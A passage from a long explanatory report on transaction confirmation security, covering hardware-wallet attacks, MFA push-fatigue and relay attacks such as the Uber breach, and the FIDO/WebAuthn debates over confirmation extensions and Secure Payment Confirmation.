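Rashid described two other attacks. Someone with brief access to a wallet already in use could modify it to record its secrets. Malware could trick the owner into installing false software on the general-purpose chip, for example during a genuine update, and then control the screen and buttons. In its bulletin on the flaw, Ledger (2018) accepts that modified software could fake button presses but notes that Rashid had not demonstrated this.

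Rashid says Ledger judged the flaw implausible when he reported it on 11 November 2017. He sent a working demonstration three days later, and Ledger released firmware update 1.4 in March 2018. The company maintains that the attack cannot extract keys from the secure element. That is correct for the attack Rashid demonstrated, but it does not protect a buyer whose recovery words the attacker already has.

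Ledger also says that the update fully mitigates the attack and that a successful installation proves that nobody had compromised the device. Rashid was less sure. The fix relied partly on the secure element timing the other chip's replies, although the other chip ran almost three times as fast. Ledger would not give him an advance copy to test. The secure element could still check the other chip only through that chip's own replies.

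### Buttons pressed by radio

In December 2018, Roth, Nedospasov and Datko presented attacks on several wallets in *wallet.fail* at the Chaos Communication Congress. They opened a Nano S and added a small radio receiver that could press the button electronically from a distance.

Ledger's *Still Got Your Crypto* (2018) answered that the attacker would have to modify the device, infect the owner's computer and wait nearby until the owner had entered the PIN and opened the Bitcoin app. Ledger thought a hidden camera would be easier. This is a fair assessment of the risk to an ordinary owner, but less so for someone known to hold a fortune. The attack also shows that the general-purpose chip, which reads the buttons, detects an electrical signal that need not come from a finger. Google's rules for Protected Confirmation guard against the same weakness.

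The researchers also ran their own software on the Nano S's general-purpose chip and said they had found a way past Ledger's improved check. Ledger said the researchers could not demonstrate this bypass.

Their attack on the Trezor One, made by the Czech company SatoshiLabs, was more damaging because it extracted the private keys from the device. The Block's *Researchers demo crypto hardware wallet vulnerabilities at tech conference* reports that this worked only if the owner had not set an additional passphrase. Trezor's *Past security issues* states that exploiting the flaw requires physical access and destroys the device, and that firmware 1.8.0 fixed it. The screen was irrelevant because an attacker with the keys can sign without the device.

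### Reading the screen through the power cable

In 2019, the security researcher Christian Reitter reported a different weakness to several wallet makers. The small OLED screens on many wallets draw more power when more pixels are lit, so someone measuring the power supply could partly work out what was on the screen. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's entry on the Trezor One (CVE-2019-14353), hardware hidden in a USB cable might be able to recover the PIN or the recovery words this way.

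The makers disagreed about how much this mattered.

- Ledger reproduced the leak with a modified cable and an oscilloscope. In Ledger's *OLED screen (minor) vulnerability* (2019), it reports that its team could distinguish words of a recovery phrase, but it calls the attack less practical than a camera in the room.
- In Coinkite's *Mitigations in v2.1.2*, the maker of the Coldcard wallet calls the issue unproven and completely impractical.

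Ledger's laboratory result is evidence against Coinkite's first point. Neither company knew of any real theft, but both changed their software. Ledger varied the screen's settings at random and inverted the colours around secrets, and Coinkite added random noise to the display and hid most PIN digits. Trezor fixed its model in firmware 1.8.2.

The leak matters in the few minutes when the screen shows the recovery words. It doesn't affect payment confirmation, since the address and amount will soon be public on the network and the attacker can't change them. Owners can avoid the leak by powering the device from a battery or their own wall charger during setup.

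### Trezor's safe and what it did not cover

Trezor added a secure element to the Safe 3 (2023) and the Safe 5 (2024). *Why Secure Elements make a crucial difference to Hardware Wallet Security* (2025), by Ledger's research team, the Donjon, calls this a large improvement because a thief could no longer cheaply extract the keys from a stolen device. Ledger is Trezor's rival and the article favours Ledger's approach, but Trezor confirmed the main finding.

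The Donjon team removed the general-purpose chip from a Safe 3, altered its software using special equipment and soldered it back. The device still passed both of Trezor's checks. The first confirms that the secure element is genuine and that the general-purpose chip holds a secret the two share, which the researchers had read out of the chip. The second, like Ledger's in 2018, has the chip compute a result from its own software, and it failed for a similar reason. The altered device could generate keys that an attacker could predict, so the attacker could later steal the money from anywhere.

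Trezor (2024) acknowledges that the researchers bypassed some of the Safe 3's protections against tampering before delivery. It says the Safe 5 is not affected because it has a newer chip. The Donjon agrees that nobody had published a comparable attack on that chip by March 2025.

Secure elements have faults too. In June 2026, according to Coin Insider's *Trezor Says Safe 7 Funds Secure After Chip Flaw*, the makers disclosed that the Donjon had used a laser to extract some secrets from a secure element in Trezor's newest model, the Safe 7. Trezor said users did not need to act and that it had no evidence of attacks outside the laboratory.

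### Flaws that need only the computer

A hardware wallet's main purpose is to withstand a hostile computer, and the flaws that most directly undermine it are software bugs that make the device display the wrong thing. Attacks with lasers and soldering irons get attention at conferences, but they are less relevant to that purpose.

Malware can hide a theft in the change from a Bitcoin payment. A wallet spends whole coins that the owner has received before, so paying 0.7 bitcoin from coins worth 0.8 creates two outputs, 0.7 for the recipient and 0.1 in change for the owner. As BitBox's *a theft attack on trezor model t* explains, wallets usually don't show the change. If malware can make the device mistake a thief's address for the owner's change address, the money goes to the thief and the screen shows only the genuine payment. Trezor's list of past issues includes reports of malicious change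 in 2015, 2019 and 2020. Trezor rates all three critical, and none of the attacks needed physical access.

More recent flaws involve smart contracts, which are programs that run on a network such as Ethereum. A transaction that uses one carries instructions for it, known as calldata. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65058* (2026) describes a fault in three Trezor models. They received long calldata in pieces, asked the user to confirm only the first piece and signed all of them. Splitting up long messages probably also caused the Dutch card reader's faulty OK button. In another case, reported in May 2026, the released software lacked a safeguard. According to Trezor's *Ethereum's SLIP-24 payment-request branch in production firmware signs attacker calldata* (2026), a hostile computer could add its own calldata while the device displayed a normal, verified currency swap.

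Trezor has fixed these faults, along with two it listed in August 2026 in which devices signed Monero or Cardano data without showing it. Because Trezor publishes such flaws, it looks worse than makers that publish less. Still, its record shows how hard it is to ensure that what you see is what you sign when each currency has its own format and optional fields.

### Comparing forty characters

Even a device that displays everything correctly depends on the user to check a long address. An Ethereum address has 40 hexadecimal digits (0–9 and a–f) and no name attached.

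Ivanov and Yan built malware that exploits this. When the user copies the landlord's address, the malware replaces it in the clipboard with one of the attacker's addresses that has the same beginning and end. The device then displays the attacker's address. The malware needed no special privileges on the computer. Ivanov and Yan tested it with four wallets from Ledger, Trezor and KeepKey, and all three makers confirmed the danger.

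An attacker must generate addresses at random until one matches, and each additional matching digit makes this 16 times harder. Matching the first four and last four digits requires having about 4.3 billion addresses ready. Ivanov and Yan calculated that an attacker with ordinary PCs and storage could match ten digits, a quarter of the address, about half the time. The remaining digits are random, so a user who also checked two digits in the middle would catch all but one in 256 of these substitutions.

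How many digits of an address people check is an open question. Ivanov and Yan observed that users check no more than four at each end, and several wallet owners told them informally that they looked at a few digits or none. In a study they cite, ten people compared Bitcoin addresses on a KeepKey wallet. Most caught some but not all of the changed addresses, and participants approved false addresses more often when more characters matched. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but the trend is plausible. MetaMask, a widely used wallet program, encouraged partial checking by replacing 80 per cent of an address with dots.

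Address poisoning exploits the same habit without malware. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) describes how an attacker watches the public record of transfers, creates an address that resembles one the victim has dealt with, and uses it to send the victim a transfer of little or no value. The false address then appears in the victim's history, and the victim may copy it for the next payment. A hardware wallet helps less here than against clipboard malware, because all 40 digits on the device will match the address the user copied. To notice the substitution, the user would have to compare the address with the landlord's own message or ask the landlord.

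### Transactions the device can't explain

Some approvals involve more than an address and an amount. Suppose the user pays the rent in a euro-based token instead of ether. The transaction then goes to the token's contract, and its calldata contains a four-byte code meaning "transfer", the landlord's address and the amount in the token's smallest unit. A device that recognises the code and the token can show a payment of 250 euros to the landlord. Otherwise, it may show the contract's address and a string of digits, or only a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. Approving a transaction from such a screen is called blind signing, and it contributed to the theft of about 1.5 billion dollars from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

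Qin and Duan studied how people judge these requests, using imitations of MetaMask's screens rather than a hardware wallet. In a survey of 50 people, most of them experienced, 78 per cent said they checked the amount and 71 per cent the recipient, but few looked at fields such as the expiry time. Function names were the hardest part to understand.

They then showed 30 people eight requests and asked which they would sign.

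| Request | Would sign | Average risk rating, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote in an organisation | 70% | 2.00 |
| Log in to a marketplace | 47% | 3.27 |
| Let a contract spend a limited amount | 43% | 2.93 |
| Let a contract spend without limit | 40% | 4.33 |
| Phishing request | 40% | 3.10 |
| Move funds to another network | 23% | 3.38 |

Participants were suspicious of the wrong things. They rated the phishing request as less risky than an ordinary login, and more of them would have signed it than would have moved funds to another network. The sample was small and no real money was at stake, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people lose money this way.

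In a larger experiment with 128 people, half saw the same kind of request with a plain-language explanation and a coloured risk rating. They identified risky requests more accurately and with less effort than the other half. However, the explanations came from software on the computer, so malware could alter them. To prevent this, a hardware wallet would have to produce the explanations itself or check a signature on them, as makers and developers have begun to do with readable transaction descriptions.

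An AI agent that prepares transactions takes the place of the wallet software, and the device can treat its requests like any others from an untrusted computer. But the user may find it harder to check the address. Someone paying a landlord can get the right address from the landlord, while someone whose agent chose the seller may have no source for it except the agent. Matching all 40 digits of the address would then show that the device is about to sign what the agent proposed, but not that the seller is genuine.

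## Push approvals, fatigue attacks and number matching

A push approval is a notification on a person's phone that asks whether to allow a sign-in. Many companies require one after the password as part of multifactor authentication (MFA), and some services accept one instead of a password. A hardware wallet shows a prompt only when software on the owner's computer sends it a transaction, whereas a push approval appears whenever anyone, anywhere, enters the right password. An attacker who has the password can therefore trigger the genuine prompt at will. In September 2022 an attacker got into Uber's internal systems after a contractor accepted one of these prompts.

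### How a stranger raises a genuine prompt

Suppose a thief has bought the password to the landlord's e-mail account. From that mailbox the thief could send tenants a new account number for the rent. An ordinary push approval works like this:

1. The thief types the landlord's address and password into the real sign-in page.
2. The server checks the password and sends a signal to an app on the landlord's phone.
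3. The phone shows a notification with buttons for Approve and Deny. Some services add the city that the request came from.
4. If the landlord taps Approve, the server lets the thief in. If the landlord taps Deny or doesn't answer in time, the server refuses.

The thief needs no malware on the phone. The app and the server work as designed, and only someone holding the phone can tap the button. The weakness is that the tap approves a sign-in to the account without identifying which sign-in it is approving, and it doesn't depend on anything the landlord typed or saw elsewhere. *Bypassing Push-based Second Factor and Passwordless Authentication with Human-Indistinguishable Notifications* (Jubur, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021) describes the notification as "not uniquely bound to the user's login session". Class B3 of the Orange Book let the computer open the trusted path without waiting for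 the user, and push approvals extend that ability to anyone with the password.

In a fatigue attack, also called push bombing, the attacker keeps sending requests until the user accepts one. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns in *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) that someone with a stolen password can send hundreds of requests in a short time. The user may accept one by accident, to make the requests stop, or because they mistake it for their own.

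Attackers don't always need to flood users with prompts. Weinert (2022), then Microsoft's director of identity security, wrote in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* that about 1 per cent of users accept a simple approval request on the first try, but he gave no details of the studies behind that figure. If it is right, an attacker who has 300 stolen passwords and sends each owner a single prompt has about a 95 per cent chance of getting into at least one account. One account may be enough if all 300 people work for the same company.

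### The Uber intrusion

According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker probably bought a contractor's company password on the dark web, after malware on the contractor's own device had exposed it. The attacker then tried repeatedly to sign in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor didn't approve the first requests but eventually accepted one.

From there the attacker reached several other employees' accounts, which gave them elevated permissions in tools including G-Suite and Slack. The attacker posted a message to a company-wide Slack channel and made some internal sites display a graphic image. Uber said the attacker had also downloaded internal Slack messages and information from a tool its finance team used for invoices, but it found no sign of access to the systems that run its apps or to customers' card numbers. Uber blamed Lapsus$, a group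 it said had breached Microsoft, Cisco, Samsung, Nvidia and Okta earlier that year.

By approving a single push request, the contractor let the attacker reach far more than one account. KPMG's *Lessons to learn from the Uber security breach* (2022) attributes much of the damage to a shared network folder that held scripts containing administrators' credentials.

Accounts differ on how much deception was involved. *Uber is taken for a ride by a hacker again*, from the security consultancy HALOCK, cites reports that the attacker claimed to have texted an employee, posing as corporate IT, and persuaded them to reveal a password. Uber traced the password to malware and mentioned no such message. TechRepublic's *Uber exposes Lapsus$ extortion group for security breach* says the contractor was tricked into approving the request, but Uber's wording would also fit someone who simply got tired of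 the prompts.

In either case, a fake message from IT would have helped the attacker by explaining why the phone kept buzzing, much as the upgrade notice explained the missing picture on the bank's website.

### A prompt that arrives with the user's own

An attacker's request looks less suspicious when it arrives seconds after the user has tried to sign in than when it arrives at three in the morning. Jubur and colleagues tested requests timed this way with 20 people, who each signed in 32 times to a simulated service using a computer and an Android phone. In half of the sessions, an attacker signed in just after the user, so the phone showed three requests, with the attacker's two above the user's own. The researchers had told participants to deny or ignore anything that looked wrong.

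| Request | Sessions in which participants approved it |
| --- | --- |
| The user's own, with no attack | 98.4% |
| The attacker's, showing the user's location and network address | 98.7% |
| The attacker's, showing a different location and address | 68.2% |

Nearly all participants noticed they were getting more than one request, but only about a fifth attributed this to malicious activity. Most of the others did not know why it was happening or thought the system had sent duplicates.

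The sample is small, and the participants weren't using their own accounts. They also met an attack in every second session, far more often than anyone would in practice. The researchers estimate that repeating the attack two or three times would raise the 68 per cent to about 90 or 97 per cent, but this assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Nine of the 20 participants fell for every attack with the wrong location and four fell for none, so repetition could not have raised the rate above 80 per cent in this group.

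The large gap between Weinert's 1 per cent and these results probably comes mostly from timing. An attacker can often guess when people will sign in. Jubur and colleagues examined a year of logs from 26,144 users at a university and found that sign-ins peaked sharply on the first day of term. A caller posing as technical support can also ask the victim to sign in. Duo Push, Authy, LastPass, Facebook and OpenOTP all allowed near-simultaneous requests when the researchers tested them.

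### Typing a number from the sign-in screen

Number matching requires the user to type a number from the sign-in page into the phone. When the thief enters the landlord's password, the thief's screen shows a two-digit number, and the landlord's phone prompts for it. The landlord can't see the number, so an annoyed tap won't approve the sign-in, and a random guess would be right about one time in a hundred.

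Number matching also ties each approval to one particular sign-in. If the landlord is signing in at the same time as the thief and types the number from their own screen into the thief's request, the server refuses it because the number doesn't match.

Number matching works because the server checks the number, and users can't type a number without having looked at it. In *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method* (2025), Jubur, Saxena and Reegu tested a similar design in which users compare a code on the phone with one on the sign-in page, then tap Approve or Deny. Users can therefore approve a request without comparing the codes. The 65 participants approved more than 95 per cent of the genuine requests, but also about half of those with codes that didn't match. Neither the length of the code nor signing in on the phone instead of a PC made a significant difference.

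*Countering Concurrent Login Attacks in Just Tap Push based Authentication* (2021) proposes other ways to make the user reproduce what the browser shows, such as moving a key in the direction shown or choosing the same shape. Participants rated several versions about as highly as a plain tap and well above typing a PIN, although the researchers had not told them what problem the design was meant to solve.

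#### How it became mandatory

Microsoft began offering number matching as a preview in November 2021, and Weinert wrote in September 2022 that almost 10,000 companies were using it daily. On 31 October, CISA (2022) recommended it, but only for organizations that could not yet adopt phishing-resistant methods. On 8 May 2023 Microsoft began requiring it for all push notifications from its Authenticator app (*How number matching works in multifactor authentication push notifications for Authenticator*), and companies could no longer turn it off.

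Microsoft says that servers without certain updates, and older versions of the software that connects some remote-access systems to its sign-in service, still show plain Approve and Deny prompts. People who sign in to Outlook or Teams on the same phone as Authenticator can also answer Yes or No. Microsoft sees no extra risk in this because the prompt appears only on the device that started the sign-in. That is a reasonable defence against a thief at another computer, but it wouldn't stop malware that controls the phone.

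#### Evidence that it works

Weinert reports that number matching and added context (the location and the app's name) eliminated fatigue attacks in studies "in live customer environments". He gives no counts, he tested the two measures together, and his employer makes the product. The claim is still plausible, because repeated prompts gain an attacker very little when users can't approve them just by tapping.

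There is less evidence from after the mandate. Microsoft counted about 6,000 fatigue attempts a day between July 2022 and June 2023, but that period ended only weeks after the mandate, and the count doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. Microsoft does not appear to have published a comparable figure for any later year.

### Passing the number on

Number matching shows that the approver can see the sign-in screen, or has heard from someone who can. It doesn't show that the screen is honest. A thief can exploit this with a relay site, which sits between the victim and the real service:

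1. The landlord follows a link in an e-mail to the thief's copy of the sign-in page and types the password.
2. The relay enters the password on the real page, which returns the number 47.
3. The relay shows 47 on its own page.
4. The landlord types 47 into the genuine app.
5. The server signs in the relay's browser session, and the thief has the mailbox.

A thief can also get past number matching by starting a sign-in, calling the landlord as "technical support" and reading the number out. When Microsoft introduced number matching, Risky Biz News noted that attackers posing as IT staff had already bypassed it in some cases. Being asked to enter a number may make such a call more convincing, since real support staff also ask people to verify themselves.

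In *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026), Microsoft describes a relay kit offered as a service, which let even unskilled criminals get past MFA. The kit appeared in August 2023, and its customers' campaigns eventually reached more than 500,000 organizations a month. Microsoft had already listed relays alongside fatigue attacks in January 2023, so the mandate didn't create them, though it may have made them more attractive.

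### Limits on requests

A server could cap the number of requests it sends to a phone, which would end the flood but would not stop the 1 per cent of users who accept the first one. Blocking overlapping sign-ins would stop the attack that Jubur and colleagues tested, but they point out that honest sign-ins can overlap too, because users often try again after mistyping a password or missing a lost notification, and couples and colleagues share accounts. Locking the account after several denials would let anyone who knew the password lock the owner out.

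The server asks for approval only after it has accepted the password, so an unexpected request means that someone else probably has the password. CISA therefore advises companies to investigate denied requests and to train staff to report them. Weinert recommends automatically forcing a password change when a risky sign-in fails at the approval step. The attacker then can't send more requests, and the owner can carry on with the new password.

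Illinois State University lets users deny and report a request, which blocks the attacker and alerts its security office. It tells them to be suspicious of repeated requests between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m. Companies can also look for repeated requests themselves, since fatigue attacks are "noisy events", according to Okta's *Everything is Yes*.

Another approach is to ask less often. Duo's *MFA Fatigue* recommends remembering a user's device and prompting again only when the approval expires or something about the sign-in looks new. Duo reasons that people who get fewer routine requests are more likely to read an unusual one, though it is discussing its own product.

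Showing the location gives limited protection. Most of the attacks in the 2021 experiment succeeded even though the prompt showed the wrong location, and only 15 per cent of the participants said they always checked the details. If the attacker were in the same city as the user, the location would look right. People who can't see the screen can also easily miss the details. *Broken Access* (2026) tested push approvals with screen readers and found that the attacker's request replaced the user's own in both Google's and Duo's systems. Duo's system gave no details of the attacker's device, which made the two requests nearly identical.

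### Push attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent reports attribute most of the growth in attacks to other methods. Microsoft's (2026) latest yearly threat report, published on 1 October, covers July 2025 to June 2026. Attackers got in through phishing in 23 per cent of the intrusions Microsoft investigated, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). Other social engineering fell from 15 to 7 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (2026). These cases come from companies that called Microsoft in, so they may not represent attacks in general.

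The published summaries don't include a share for push bombing. Germain UX, a software vendor, puts push bombing at 14 per cent of social engineering incidents. That figure and Microsoft's 7 per cent probably measure different things, but if both applied to the same set of intrusions, push bombing would account for about 1 per cent of them.

The mix of attempted attacks differs from the mix of successful intrusions. According to SOCRadar's summary, more than 97 per cent of the identity attacks that Microsoft saw in early 2025 were password guessing, while relays, stolen sessions and attacks on MFA systems made up less than 3 per cent. Guessing is automated and takes little effort, so its share of attempts is a poor measure of the damage. Guessing also supplies the passwords that a fatigue attack needs.

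Microsoft's 2026 report again advises companies to adopt phishing-resistant sign-in. This usually means FIDO, a family of standards under which a phone or security key signs with a private key that works only for the website where the user registered it. A relay at another address gets nothing it can use, and a distant attacker has no approval request to send. Companies that give up push approvals could also end up with something worse, such as codes sent by text message or voice call, which CISA's *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* accepts only as a last resort.

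Phishing-resistant methods protect the sign-in itself. Microsoft's January 2023 list also included attacks that steal the token a browser keeps after sign-in, which lets its holder act as the user until it expires. A thief with a stolen token could email the tenants from the landlord's mailbox without triggering a prompt.

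## Transaction confirmation in FIDO and Web Authentication

A FIDO signature protects a sign-in from relay sites and push bombing. To approve a payment, the bank also needs evidence that the user saw the amount and the payee, which an ordinary FIDO signature does not contain. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) included a confirmation text in the first version of Web Authentication (WebAuthn), the standard that lets websites use FIDO through the browser, but browsers did not support it and W3C later removed it. A narrower scheme, Secure Payment Confirmation, works in Chrome and Edge, but the browser draws the prompt, so malware that controls the browser can still falsify it.

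### What a passkey signs

A passkey is one of FIDO's site-specific private keys. The authenticator that holds it may be part of a phone or laptop, or it may be a security key, a small device that usually plugs into a USB port. Under W3C's *Web Authentication*, a sign-in to a bank works like this:

1. The bank's server sends the browser a random, single-use challenge.
2. The browser writes a short text called the client data, which contains the challenge, the site's address and the type of request.
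3. The browser computes a 32-byte hash of the client data and sends it to the authenticator with the site's domain.
4. The user touches the authenticator or gives a fingerprint or PIN.
5. The authenticator signs the hash together with some data of its own.

```
signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data || SHA-256(client data))
```

The authenticator data contains a hash of the domain, a counter, and flags that record whether the user was present and whether a fingerprint or PIN verified them. The bank learns that someone with the right authenticator consented at the bank's real address in answer to this challenge, but it doesn't learn what was on the screen at the time.

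Most security keys have no screen, and adding one would not help much, because the browser hashes the client data, which contains the challenge, and sends the key only the hash. Petr Dvořák of the Czech company Wultra, which makes an authenticator with a display, discovered this after his team had started building it. He found the challenge "essentially useless as the bearer of the data" because the device cannot read it.

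### Putting the payment order in the challenge

A bank can still tie a passkey signature to a payment by computing the challenge from the order:

```
challenge = SHA-256(payment order || random number)
```

If malware changes the order after the user has approved it, the challenge no longer matches and the bank refuses the payment. The security company Thales documents such a scheme, in which the server adds the random number and records how it derived the challenge. The bank's application is responsible for showing the details and asking for consent.

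This doesn't help if malware in the browser changes the rent order before it reaches the bank. The bank then computes a challenge for the thief's order, and the user, who still sees the original payment on the page, touches the security key. Even without malware on the laptop, a malicious script in the bank's page, perhaps loaded from an outside supplier, can alter both the order and the display.

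W3C's specification *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) lists three objections to this method: the challenge exists to prevent replay, each bank would have to invent its own format, and WebAuthn has no rule for showing the user anything stored in the challenge. In *Secure Payment Confirmation (W3C Standard)*, a talk for the Swiss security firm cnlab, Verbücheln (2025) adds that an attacker might use a payment approval to log in, or a login to approve a payment, since the two look alike.

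The browser's own window can also mislead users. According to a bug report on WebKit Bugzilla, the bug tracker for Safari's browser engine, people approving a payment saw the question "Do you want to sign-in".

### UAF and txAuthSimple

Confirmation texts are older than WebAuthn. FIDO's Universal Authentication Framework (UAF), a protocol for phone apps, already had a separate operation called transaction confirmation. According to the UAF specification, which Shin quotes, ordinary authentication requires the user to trust the whole application, which can do anything once it has a connection, while transaction confirmation requires only the component that displays the text to be trustworthy.

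*FIDO Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (Lindemann and Leddy, 2020) describes how UAF confirms transactions. The bank sends text or an image with its challenge. A trusted component displays this content, and if the user approves, the authenticator signs a hash of it. The content may be shown by privileged software on the phone, on a trusted screen of the GlobalPlatform type, or on a separate device. If the authenticator sent attestation when the user registered it, the bank can look up its model in a FIDO database to see which kind of display it uses.

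WebAuthn Level 1, which became a standard in March 2019, included a similar extension called txAuthSimple. *WebAuthn and Web Payments*, a 2020 discussion among the standard's developers, explains that the site could supply any text, such as an order to transfer $1,000 between two accounts. The authenticator displayed the text and signed a hash of it only if the user agreed.

The extension needed browser support because the browser passes every request to the authenticator. Lundberg (2018) wrote in December 2018 that most browsers did not support it yet. The developers removed it from Level 2, which W3C published in 2021. When someone later asked for it back, Lundberg replied that the extension was still in the official register and that browsers were free to support it. He wrote that putting it back in the specification would change nothing, because somebody would still have to persuade the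 browser makers to support it.

The specification of txAuthSimple required the authenticator to display the transaction, which excluded every security key without a screen. In August 2020, Lindemann and Leddy proposed that privileged software, such as the browser, could show the text for those keys. They argued that customers would then no longer have to fetch a phone, unlock it, open a notification and read the payment again. They ended the paper by asking companies for use cases that might persuade browser makers.

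A prompt drawn by the browser protects against fewer attacks than one drawn by the authenticator. Lindemann and Leddy concede that the signed text proves what the user saw only if the computer "was not badly compromised". Lindemann (2020) argued that both kinds of display defeat malicious scripts in a web page, and that on current phones a malicious app cannot easily infect the browser. That is a fair argument for phones, but the browser malware in the rent example runs on a laptop.

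### The attempts of 2024 and 2025

In February 2024, Lindemann submitted *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation* as a pull request, a proposed change to the standard's text. The new version would let either the browser or the authenticator display the transaction. If only the browser displayed it, the text would go into the client data. If the authenticator displayed it, the text would also appear in the data that the authenticator itself signs, so the bank could tell which of them had shown it.

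Tim Cappalli (2025), an editor of the standard, closed the proposal on 2 April 2025. By then Lindemann had also drafted a structured version, which replaced the free text with defined transaction types so that the browser could distinguish a transfer between accounts from the release of health data. Miller closed that version on 11 June without giving a reason in the closure notice (*Structured confirmation extension*, 2025).

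#### The case against

John Bradley of Yubico, which makes security keys, gave the fullest statement of the opposing view shortly before the first closure. Bradley (2025) wrote that nobody had deployed the extensions in WebAuthn, apart from a short-lived Android experiment, and that FIDO had documented the UAF version but nobody had implemented it for users.

The part about WebAuthn is consistent with the other evidence, but the part about UAF is too strong. Lindemann and Leddy reported UAF deployments in phone and smartwatch apps, and the login software company Nevis writes in *Transaction confirmation* that banks often use the feature. The lack of use in WebAuthn is also weak evidence about demand, since a website can't use an extension that browsers ignore.

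The second objection is that the website writes the text. The W3C group worried about "untrusted text in a trusted UI", according to a comment by M.A., who opposed the closure. People tend to trust a window that the browser draws, and a website could fill it with a false explanation of what the user is approving. Bradley (2020) had already named the browsers' reluctance to display such text as the first problem to solve, and Waite called the mixture of untrusted text and trusted UI "a recipe for user confusion".

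This objection is strongest against free text. Büttner and Gruschka (2021), in *Enhancing FIDO Transaction Confirmation with Structured Data Formats*, supported transaction confirmation but warned that a plain message can be ambiguous in ways that could become vulnerabilities. Waite himself thought a structured extension for financial transactions might be feasible, with the browser or authenticator in full control of the presentation. Lindemann's second proposal moved in that direction but also failed, so the worry about free text can't fully explain why.

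Bradley's remaining objection applies to both versions. Users would have to understand that the gesture they use to sign in sometimes also signs an agreement. He thought designers could make this clear, but only with a lot of work. Microsoft's tests, in which few participants could explain a UAC prompt, suggest his worry is reasonable.

#### The case for

Proponents answered that users already approve transactions with passkeys, but without a protected display. When the browser refuses to show the site's text, the site shows it in the page, where any script can change it. Dvořák (2025) found it perverse to build a protocol around signing a challenge and then defend not letting the authenticator show that challenge. He also asked why Secure Payment Confirmation did not face the same objection. Bradley replied that browsers accept it because its information is tightly limited and they present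 it as a payment.

The browser scheme covers only payments, not other sensitive actions. *Revised txAuthSimple extension* (Lindemann, 2024) gives the example of a patient who agrees to share health data with a hospital. Banks also object that the scheme does not send the payment to the authenticator's screen. Dvořák (2024) wrote that unless it does, it would be difficult for any FIDO2 product (the current generation of the standards) to comply with banking rules. This overstates the requirement, since European payment law does not require a display on the authenticator, but such a display would make it much easier for a bank to show that it complies.

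Each side had a commercial interest. Lindemann's employer, Nok Nok, sells confirmation software, and Dvořák's company sells an authenticator with a screen. Yubico's keys have no screen.

#### Where it stands in late 2026

Lindemann (2025) asked W3C on 28 October 2025, at the request of FIDO's working group, to reopen the discussion of confirmation (*Re-Open "confirmation" discussion (see PR#2020)*). He wanted an official way to send a prompt to an authenticator with a display, and to have the browser show the prompt when the authenticator has no display. W3C's mailing list index (2026) lists a reply on 5 January 2026, but no decision appears to have followed.

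WebAuthn Level 3 became a finished standard on 25 August 2026, and new features will go into Level 4, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. Level 3 has no confirmation extension. The *self-issued* blog, which follows the work closely, lists among the next steps a proposed extension for signing arbitrary data with a key linked to the passkey. A site could use it to get a signature over the payment order itself, but the extension would not by itself show the order to the user.

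### Secure Payment Confirmation

Google and the payments company Stripe started Secure Payment Confirmation for online shopping, where the customer is on a shop's website but the customer's bank has to approve the payment. A shop can ask for a signature made with the bank's passkey if the bank allowed this when the customer registered. W3C's specification describes the following sequence:

1. The shop contacts the bank, which returns a challenge and the identifiers of the customer's passkeys.
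2. The shop's page gives these to the browser with the amount, the currency, the payee, and the name and icon of the card or account.
3. The browser shows the details in a window of its own. The customer can accept, ask to approve in another way, or cancel.
4. If the customer accepts, the browser writes the displayed details into the client data, and the passkey signs the hash after a fingerprint, face or PIN check.
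5. The shop forwards the result to the bank, which checks the signature and compares each detail with the payment it is about to make.

A bank can also use the scheme on its own site. The client data for the rent payment would then look roughly like this:

```
{
  "type": "payment.get",
  "challenge": "(from the bank)",
  "origin": "https://bank.example",
  "payment": {
    "rpId": "bank.example",
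    "topOrigin": "https://bank.example",
    "payeeName": "(the landlord)",
    "total": { "currency": "EUR", "value": "250.00" },
    "instrument": { "displayName": "Current account", "icon": "..." },
    "browserBoundPublicKey": "..."
  }
}
```

The signed data closely matches what the browser displayed. For example, if the browser can't load a logo, it blanks that logo's address in the data, so the bank knows the user didn't see it.

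There is no field for the payee's account number, only a name, a web address or both. A web address is enough to identify a shop, but for a bank transfer the bank would probably have to put the account number in the name field, for the same reason as in an Android Protected Confirmation prompt.

#### What the browser's window protects against

A malicious script in the page can change the 250-euro rent order to 2,500 euros for a stranger and then ask the browser to show the original order. If the user approves, the signed data contains 250 euros and the landlord's name, and the bank rejects it because it doesn't match the order in its system. If the script gives the browser the changed order instead, the user sees the new amount and payee. The bank's comparison also catches a dishonest shop that tells the bank 100 dollars but shows the customer 1 dollar.

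The bank has to check the type of request as well as the signature, so that it can tell a payment from a login. W3C warns that a malicious shop could otherwise submit a customer's payment signature to the bank's login page and get into the customer's account.

Malware that controls the browser can show 250 euros and write 2,500 into the client data, and the authenticator will sign the hash without detecting the mismatch. W3C claims protection only against websites and scripts, and Verbücheln calls the protection on a compromised device weak. The specification also defines a test mode, which website developers need for automated tests, in which the browser skips its window and behaves as if the user had accepted. This is possible because the display is only a step in the browser's program.

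#### Browser-bound keys

Many passkeys now synchronise between a person's devices through an Apple, Google or other account. This is convenient, but a bank that counts the passkey as something the customer has may no longer know which device the customer used. Some payment companies also doubt that a synchronised passkey meets the legal requirement.

The browser therefore creates a second, browser-bound key pair that stays on one device and signs the same client data as the passkey. The passkey's signature covers the browser-bound public key, so an attacker can't substitute their own. When a customer first pays from a new laptop, the bank sees an unfamiliar key and can ask for further proof.

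The browser may keep this key in a protected chip but doesn't have to. Chrome 148, due in May 2026, lets a page check whether hardware storage is available, according to the minutes of W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2026). *Intent to Ship*, Google's notice of the change, explains that some sites want to use the scheme only when hardware storage is available. The browser reports the result to a script without the signature that attestation would provide.

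#### Payment law and browser support

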